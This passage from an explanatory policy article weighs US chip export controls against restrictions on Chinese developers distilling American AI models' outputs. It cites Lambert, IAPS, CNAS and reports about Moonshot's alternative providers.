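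Sanctions on Chinese developers could also affect American companies that use their models. Companies that pay Alibaba or Moonshot for access would have to stop. It is less clear whether a company that had already downloaded a free copy of Kimi could keep using it.

### Is it enough to restrict chips?

Lambert argued in Interconnects in February that Anthropic and the rest of the industry should choose their battles. Governments can stop chips at a border, but anyone with an account can collect a model's outputs, so fully restricting distillation "seems almost impossible". Lambert wrote that restricting chip sales would have far more impact. Uren was just as sceptical about stopping extraction in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (July 2026).

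CNAS and IAPS want to restrict access to both outputs and chips, partly because they think large-scale distillation still takes a lot of chips. IAPS also argues that companies extract because getting caught has almost no consequences, so detection alone won't change their behaviour and the government has to add penalties. Lambert and the two institutes agree that chip controls are valuable but disagree about whether fighting extraction is worth the effort.

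Events since February have weakened Lambert's point about difficulty. Anthropic's early figures suggest that one provider can stop most of the extraction it knows about, and the government took four years after chip controls began to require licences for data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies on a large scale. But Moonshot's reported switch to Google and Meta supports Lambert's point. A single lax provider or good open-weight model can supply everyone, and anyone can copy a dataset, whereas a chip can serve only one customer at a time.

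Lambert's account of why companies extract model outputs also supports restricting access to both outputs and chips. Some Chinese developers have more money than they can spend on chips, Lambert explains, and buying a model's outputs is one of the few other ways to get more compute. If the United States restricts only chips, that money will go to extraction, and if it restricts only extraction, more of the money will go to rented and smuggled chips. Moonshot has lost some access to both outputs and chips and is reportedly looking for substitutes for both.

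The stronger argument for putting chips first is that they take longer to replace than model outputs. A developer that loses access to Claude can distill from another model, pay experts to write examples, or use more compute to train its model on its own attempts. Replacing Nvidia's chips takes much longer because Huawei can make so few. Chan told VOA that the gap with American models will probably widen in the near term as Chinese developers move to domestic hardware, but that the move could leave China less vulnerable to American restrictions later. Cutting off model outputs may similarly push China to build the data industry it lacks, which would probably take less time than replacing the chips.
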